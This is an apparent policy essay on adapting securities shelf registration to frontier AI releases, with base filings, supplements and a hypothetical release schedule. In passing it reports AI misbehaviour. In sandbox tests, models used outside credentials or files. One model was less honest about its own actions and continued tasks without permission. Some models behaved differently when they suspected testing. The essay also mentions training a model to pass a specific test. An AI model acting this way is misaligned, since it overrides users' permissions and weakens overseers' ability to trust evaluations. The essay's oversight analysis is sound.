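InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would keep ordinary injury claims available even against companies that comply with a new safety law. This would give developers some reason to be careful, though a victim may struggle to prove that a particular model caused the injury. A better reply is that a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the June order. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, so an exemption could exclude such releases.

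Withdrawing a model works for harm that builds up gradually and visibly, such as flattery or a common security flaw, but it works badly for weapons, because one user may need only a few days of access and the developer may learn about the misuse much later or not at all. The laws and most of these plans focus on weapons and serious cyberattacks, so an exemption should not apply when a new model might cross a threshold for those risks, however good the developer's record.

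### Incumbents and their strongest models

Any test based on size or years of reporting helps the companies that already lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated review, and that critics fear rules that entrench them. Exempting these companies from the wait would add to their advantage. According to Mathur, Amodei told readers in November that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. A newcomer three months ahead of its rivals would lose a third of its lead if it had to wait 30 days and they did not.

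There was a safety argument for favoring large issuers in securities law, because more people watch them. But the largest AI developers have the most capable models, so a size test would exempt the models that most need review and delay weaker ones.

The usual reply is that small companies would mostly not have to wait. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier benchmarks, and Anthropic's framework covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. These exemptions work fairly well for startups in general, but they don't help the rare newcomer that reaches the frontier, which would have no record because it had never built such a model.

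Newcomers would be at less of a disadvantage if every developer could quickly earn the status that lets it skip the wait, and could use it only for models close to ones already reviewed. A newcomer would have to wait to release its first frontier model, but so would OpenAI with any model that went well beyond its last. Incumbents would keep an advantage on routine upgrades for perhaps a year, about as long as a newly listed company would wait for an automatic shelf under the SEC's 2026 proposal.

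### Choosing a test of eligibility

A regulator could choose among developers by size, reporting record, audit results or incident history. The table compares what it could learn from each.

| Test | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size (revenue or research spending) | The developer can afford thorough tests and large fines | Favors incumbents with the most capable models; no evidence of accuracy |
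| Reporting record | The developer publishes complete cards on time | A false card can also be punctual |
| Audit results | Someone checked that the tests took place and that the reported scores are right | Depends on the auditor's skill and independence; few audits exist yet |
| Incident history | How the developer's models and controls have worked in practice | Rewards companies that don't look for problems |

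Size is the weakest test for who may skip the wait, and the SEC now proposes to drop it for American companies. The SEC would instead require a record of reporting fully and on time, which would at least distinguish between AI developers. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI would have failed a strict version of this test for releasing GPT-4.1 without a card, and Google for publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's card 22 days late. But WorldCom would have passed both the size and reporting tests, so the evidence supports a good reporting record only as a minimum condition.

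An audit comes closest to giving a regulator the information it needs, but only if it covers the right figures. WorldCom's auditor had not audited the false quarterly results behind the 2001 bonds. An AI audit would have to cover the results on which later cards depend, and be finished before the developer builds several more models on top of them. The accord's signatories are to hire external auditors by the end of December, which could provide early experience, though each company will choose its own auditor.

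Incident history is the easiest test to get wrong. Anthropic recently disclosed that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A regulator that counted problems would rank it below a company that had searched less carefully, creating the incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about. A better test would be whether the developer reported serious incidents on time and corrected their causes.

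The securities record supports letting developers of any size skip the wait after about a year of complete, punctual reports and a clean audit of the results behind them. But the evidence consists more of known failures than of proof that this combination works. The SEC had reviewed ordinary filings for decades before it let the largest companies skip the wait. No AI regulator has comparable experience, so a regulator would first have to review every frontier model for a while and record how often its reviews found anything the developer had missed.

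### Losing the status

A company loses WKSI status immediately if it files its annual report late, but it loses the status for most misconduct only after a court or agency has ruled. Waiting for a ruling is too slow for AI. The court ruled on WorldCom's underwriters about three and a half years after WorldCom reported false results, and a developer releasing a model every ten weeks would release 19 models in that time.

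A missing system card or an unreported incident could immediately end a developer's privilege of releasing models without waiting for review. An auditor's finding that the developer made a false statement could suspend the privilege while the developer appealed. A developer should also lose the privilege if it skipped review by describing a major advance as a minor upgrade. Securities sales remain valid even if the issuer wrongly used an automatic shelf registration, but an AI regulator would need the power to take a wrongly released model off the market until someone had reviewed it.

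The penalty should be a return to the ordinary wait. One remedy that Anthropic's framework offers governments is to ban a developer from releasing any more covered models until it corrects its violations. That may be right for a serious danger, but a regulator would hesitate to impose it for a late card, just as the SEC kept granting waivers to large banks. The regulator could much more readily send a developer back to a 30-day queue.

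Clear grounds would also protect developers from the government. After the June order, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use export controls "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient", as TechCentral reports. If officials could withdraw the privilege at will, they would have another way to do this. Amodei's June proposal includes safeguards against political favoritism, and Anthropic's framework would let developers seek fast judicial review of penalties. The same protection should apply when a regulator grants the status, since a favored company could gain a month on its rivals with every release.

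## A base filing with supplements for frontier models, worked through

No one appears to have published a proposal to apply shelf registration to AI releases. The scheme below is therefore an extrapolation from the securities rules, though several writers have proposed parts of it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, borrows most closely from securities law. It would make developers report how far AI has automated their own research, in confidential filings modeled on the SEC's quarterly and current reports. Developers would file every quarter and report any material change in between within four business days. The plan borrows only these reports, not the base prospectus and supplement, and developers would still publish a system card or something similar with each model.

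In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) compares a register of frontier models with the registration of securities, cars and pesticides. A developer would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks, without having to meet any standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly stop its use by suspending the registration. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which Hadfield co-wrote with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, gives a more detailed plan. Developers could group models into families, keep full entries only for the most capable ones, and confirm or update the entries twice a year, which would save paperwork in much the same way as shelf registration.

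Anthropic has already tried something like a base filing. In 2025 it published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. A developer with such a report needs to show only that its next model falls within that scope.

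### What goes in each document

The base filing should state what the developer expects to stay true of every model released under it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers twelve companies, is a fair guide to the contents. Most of these companies set capability thresholds, test whether a model is approaching them, and protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The filing would also state who can stop a release and which safeguards apply to every model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives examples from OpenAI, which trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

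The base also needs full test results for at least one model, so that supplements can report how later models differ from it and readers have the original results for comparison.

Each release would come with a supplement giving new test results, changes in safeguards and known differences from the reference model. OpenAI already separates test results from safeguards internally. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work.

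Claude Fable 5.2 shows why the safeguards need their own entry. In early testing, its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic considers the new filters just as robust. Anthropic may well be right, since many of the old blocks were probably mistakes, but fewer blocks could also mean weaker protection. The supplement should therefore include tests that can distinguish between these explanations.

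In the supplement, the AI developer should list each statement in the base filing that it is relying on, with the date when someone last checked it. A bond supplement has no equivalent list, because a new bond doesn't change the company that issues it.

Between releases, the developer would update the base filing through quarterly reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what to report about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models that a company uses internally. This information belongs in the quarterly reports because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

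| Document | Securities counterpart | Contents | When the developer files it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base filing | Base prospectus and annual report | Governance, security, risk thresholds, test methods, standing safeguards, full results for a reference model | Before the first release, and again after a large capability gain or on expiry |
| Supplement | Prospectus supplement | New results, changed safeguards, known differences, statements in the base that still apply | At each release |
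| Quarterly report | Form 10-Q | Incidents, internal use, changes in security or governance, new findings about released models | Every three months |
| Current report | Form 8-K | A serious incident, or an error in an earlier filing | Within four business days |

An update that keeps the model's name would count as a release, because otherwise the scheme would not cover changes like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

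### Six releases in one year

A hypothetical developer finishes its new flagship model, Alder 1, on January 11. It submits a base filing, with Alder 1 as the reference model, and a first supplement. It finishes five more releases during the year. The table shows how long each finished model would wait if each regulatory review took 30 days. The regulator reviews only the base filings under an ordinary shelf, and under an automatic shelf even those take effect immediately.

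| Release | Ready | Filing under a shelf | Days of waiting: separate reviews | Ordinary shelf | Automatic shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1, a new flagship | January 11 | Base and supplement | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Alder 1 Code, fine-tuned for programming | March 8 | Supplement | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder 1 Mini, a smaller model | May 3 | Supplement | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder 1 with a web browser and the ability to run code, same weights | June 28 | Supplement | 30 | 0 | 0 |
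| Alder 2, a large capability gain | August 30 | New base and supplement | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Alder 2.1, a routine upgrade | November 1 | Supplement | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 180 | 60 | 0 |

For Alder 1 Code, the developer can probably rely on the base filing for biological weapons, as OpenAI did with codex-1, but it should run a quick test to confirm this. It can't rely on the base filing for cyberattacks, or for whether the model admits failing at a task, because training on code might change both.

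Alder 1 Mini is weaker than Alder 1 at everything, so the earlier results limit how capable it could be, but not how badly it might behave, as with GPT-4.1. For example, in Anthropic's sandbox test, the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 5.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the stronger Opus 5.5. If Anthropic reported only on its most capable models, as the registry plan would allow, readers might never see Sonnet's higher rate.

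The June release adds a browser and the ability to run code but no new weights, so the developer might not have to report anything under a law concerned only with changes to the trained model. But with these tools, a model that could previously only describe an attack might carry out part of one. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that a medical device built on generative AI can likewise change through its prompts, retrieval method, guardrails or the software that coordinates its steps, as well as through the model. The June supplement would therefore need tests of the whole product, including its response to malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

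Alder 2 is so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that it crosses one of the developer's thresholds. The developer chose the safeguards in the first base filing for a weaker model, so it has to file a new base. Real developers have been in a similar position. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might reach "Critical", the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

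An ordinary shelf would save 120 of the 180 days and still give the regulator a month to review each of the two models that most need it. An automatic shelf would save the other 60 days only by giving up those two reviews, which is not worth it. The totals also overstate how much separate reviews would slow the developer, because its staff could work on the next model while the last one was under review.

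A developer has an incentive to choose the lighter filing. If it passed off Alder 2 as a routine upgrade, its total wait under an ordinary shelf would fall from 60 days to 30. If the regulator decided that the new tools also needed a new base, the total would rise to 90. The developer and regulator therefore need a test for a new base that both can apply, and the model's name is not an adequate test. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, only a month after the launch. It completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

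### Five updates of three points

A numerical trigger seems to solve this. Say the reference model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of cyberattack skills, and the developer must file a new base when a model gains 5 points. The developer then releases five updates that each add 3 points.

| Update | Score | Gain since the last release | Gain since the original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
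| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

If the developer measures each update against the last release, all five need only supplements, and the model ends up 15 points above the base, three times the trigger. If it measures against the base, the second update requires a new base filing. That update, at 46, becomes the reference model. The fourth update, at 52, is 6 points higher, so it requires another base filing. Under an ordinary shelf, the developer would wait 60 days for the two new filings.

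A numerical trigger measured from a fixed base is harder to dispute than the securities rule on "fundamental" changes, but it can miss a gain spread across several tests. An update might add 4 points each in cyberattacks, biology and acting without supervision, and a model with all three gains could be considerably more dangerous than a model with only one. The developer should have to discuss the combination in the supplement even if no single score reaches the trigger.

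Safeguards can drift too. If a developer cut the number of blocked requests by 55% in each of three consecutive releases, the filters would end up blocking only about 9% as many requests as at the start. The developer might honestly describe each change in its supplement as a modest loosening since the last version, so safeguards also need to be compared with the base.

Something similar happened in the fall of 2026 with estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate in early November was about 1.9. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so two steps of 0.2 brought the estimate close to it. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a minimum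 and METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so some of the apparent rise could be better measurement. But a reader would have had to compare the later documents with the first to see the threshold getting close, because comparing each only with the one before would have shown two small changes.

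### Which facts carry over

All of this assumes that most of what a developer writes in the base filing will still be true of its next model. The evidence from recent models is mixed.

In the sandbox test, Opus 5.5, at 3.3%, would have been an almost perfect reference for Mythos 5.2, at 3.1%. If each model faced 1,800 scenarios, the two rates come to about 59 and 56 cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos 5, which might look like the natural choice because it shares the name, would have been badly misleading at 39%. Anthropic could only have learned which reference was good by running the test on the new model, which would have made a reference unnecessary.

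That error would at least have been on the safe side, unlike the one OpenAI could have made with GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI found these problems because it tested the new model, and it canceled the release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. If it had reused the earlier alignment results, it would have published a supplement that was false on the most important points.

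The same test may measure different things when it is run on a new model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall to 3.1% might therefore reflect models behaving better when they suspect a test. Test methods belong in the base filing, but the developer has to keep checking whether they still work.

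Facts about the company mostly last longer than facts about a model, but they can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, and marked down its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. Under a shelf, every supplement from those eleven months that relied on the classifier would have repeated the mistake, much as WorldCom's false quarterly figures became part of its bond documents.

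The same report contained a more debatable assessment. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic did not believe its models were yet producing two years of progress in one. METR then spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public version of the August report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

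Anthropic's statement about the threshold may still have been correct in August, since METR thought the true figure for October could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But in a shelf system, the supplements for the models Anthropic released that fall would all have incorporated the August assessment, including its account of acceleration, which an outside reviewer with good access thought too mild. METR had already criticized the same part of the argument in its review of the February report, objecting that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

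This supports concentrating outside review on the base, and some signs suggest that such review can work even when voluntary. METR (2026) reviewed the February report as it stood in late April, then wrote a second review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This resembles an SEC comment letter followed by an amended filing, except that METR published its reviews in May, about three months after the report, and Anthropic didn't have to stop releasing models in the meantime.

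Governance, security and test methods can carry over until the next periodic report, as long as someone checks them. Limits on capability can carry over to a weaker model, with a quick test. Results on honesty, obedience and attempts to escape a sandbox should not carry over. A developer using a shelf would write and wait less, but would still have to do nearly as much testing as it does now.

### Changes approved in advance

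The FDA handles frequent updates differently. Manufacturers of medical devices with AI software often want to retrain the software as they collect more data, and a new application for every version would be slow. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance dates from August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

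According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the planned changes, sets out the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact. Suppose a manufacturer has a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and plans to retrain it on images from two new brands of scanner. The manufacturer commits to testing each new version on 2,000 scans kept out of training. The new version must catch at least 95% of the strokes and do no worse than the old version for any age group. If it meets both conditions, it can go to hospitals at once. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for tumors as well, it has to file a new application.

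Shelf registration requires only disclosure, so it has nothing like the 95% rule. The stroke program's manufacturer, by contrast, can't release a worse version just by disclosing that it is worse. It also has to choose its test before it knows the result, so it can't run several tests and report only the best result.

The base filing for Alder 1 could include a plan of this kind, allowing fine-tuning for programming, smaller versions and a named list of tools, each with its own tests and limits. If one limit were a maximum rate of 5% in a sandbox test like Anthropic's, two recent Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, would pass. Sonnet 5.5, at 5.1%, would have to wait for a review, as would Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If Alder 1 Mini also exceeded the limit, the regulator would have a reason to review it, and that review would raise the developer's total wait for the year from 60 days to 90.

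A limit like this is somewhat arbitrary, since 5.1% is hardly more worrying than 4.9%. It also gives the developer a reason to train models to pass that particular test. The regulator could make that harder by keeping some of the scenarios secret and changing them regularly.

Predetermined plans suit an ordinary shelf better than an automatic one, because their value comes from an expert reviewer agreeing beforehand that the changes are acceptable and the tests are good enough. If a frontier developer could write its own plan and have it take effect on filing, it could set limits that all its models would meet.

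Medical devices are also easier to plan for. The stroke program has one job, so 2,000 scans can cover most of it, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA observed that devices built on generative AI may also accept open-ended requests, which makes it hard to confine them to an intended use. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the foundation model underneath their product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which stresses that the paper is not yet policy. If even the agency with the most experience of these plans doubts that testing before release is enough for generative AI, an AI regulator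 should not expect a list of approved changes to be enough on its own.

No plan could have covered Alder 2, because the developer did not know in January what the model would be able to do.

### Boilerplate, old facts and scattered documents

Standing documents tend to fill up with text that nobody has a reason to change. Disclosures about AI in companies' annual reports have this problem. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of the risk disclosures, notes that the SEC has pressed companies to describe AI risks specific to their own business and to back up their claims about AI. It also reports that several companies have paid fines for misleading statements.

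Developers can write reports with little boilerplate. Mowshowitz judged nearly all of Anthropic's August report to be meaningfully new, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the report was 186 pages long, and few people will read that much twice a year for each developer. It would help to bar developers from repeating text from the base filing in a supplement, and to make them cut any sentence that would be equally true of their previous model. General warnings that AI can make mistakes would appear only in the base.

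The facts in a base filing need an expiry date. A company's shelf registration lasts three years, which would be far too long for AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, needed an interim update that same year. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

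Six months seems more reasonable for a base filing, and it matches the twice-yearly checks in the registry plan. This limit would hardly affect the invented developer. Its first base would take effect on February 10, after review, and expire on August 10. It would have nothing to release between then and Alder 2, which needs a new base anyway. A developer with a release due soon after the expiry date could file the replacement a month early so that the review finishes in time. Some facts should expire sooner than the base that contains them. An audit of how well a developer protects its weights might stay valid for the full six months, while a result on deception would apply only to the version tested.

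The last problem is that readers have to combine the documents themselves. At the end of July, a hospital thinking of buying Alder 1 with the new tools would need to read the base, the supplements for Alder 1 and for the tools, and the April and July quarterly reports. If the July report corrected a figure in the base, the hospital would have to spot the conflict, as investors do with securities filings.

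An AI regulator could avoid this by requiring the developer to keep one consolidated document for each model on sale. The document would show the current version of every statement, the date it was last checked and a link to the filing it came from. Whenever the developer replaced a statement, it would have to identify the old one and explain the change. METR does something similar on a small scale in an appendix that sets out the differences between its two reviews of the February report. The developer should be as liable for the consolidated version as for the original filings, or it might treat the version most people read as marketing.

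Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that an AI registration system could struggle with the volume of filings and with evasion, and that disclosure works only if an agency has the expertise to check it. The invented developer would file two bases, six supplements and four quarterly reports in a year, so five such developers would file 60 documents, plus any current reports. A small expert staff could read that many if the supplements were short. It could not also rerun the tests in all of them, so it would have to choose a few, preferably without telling developers which ones.
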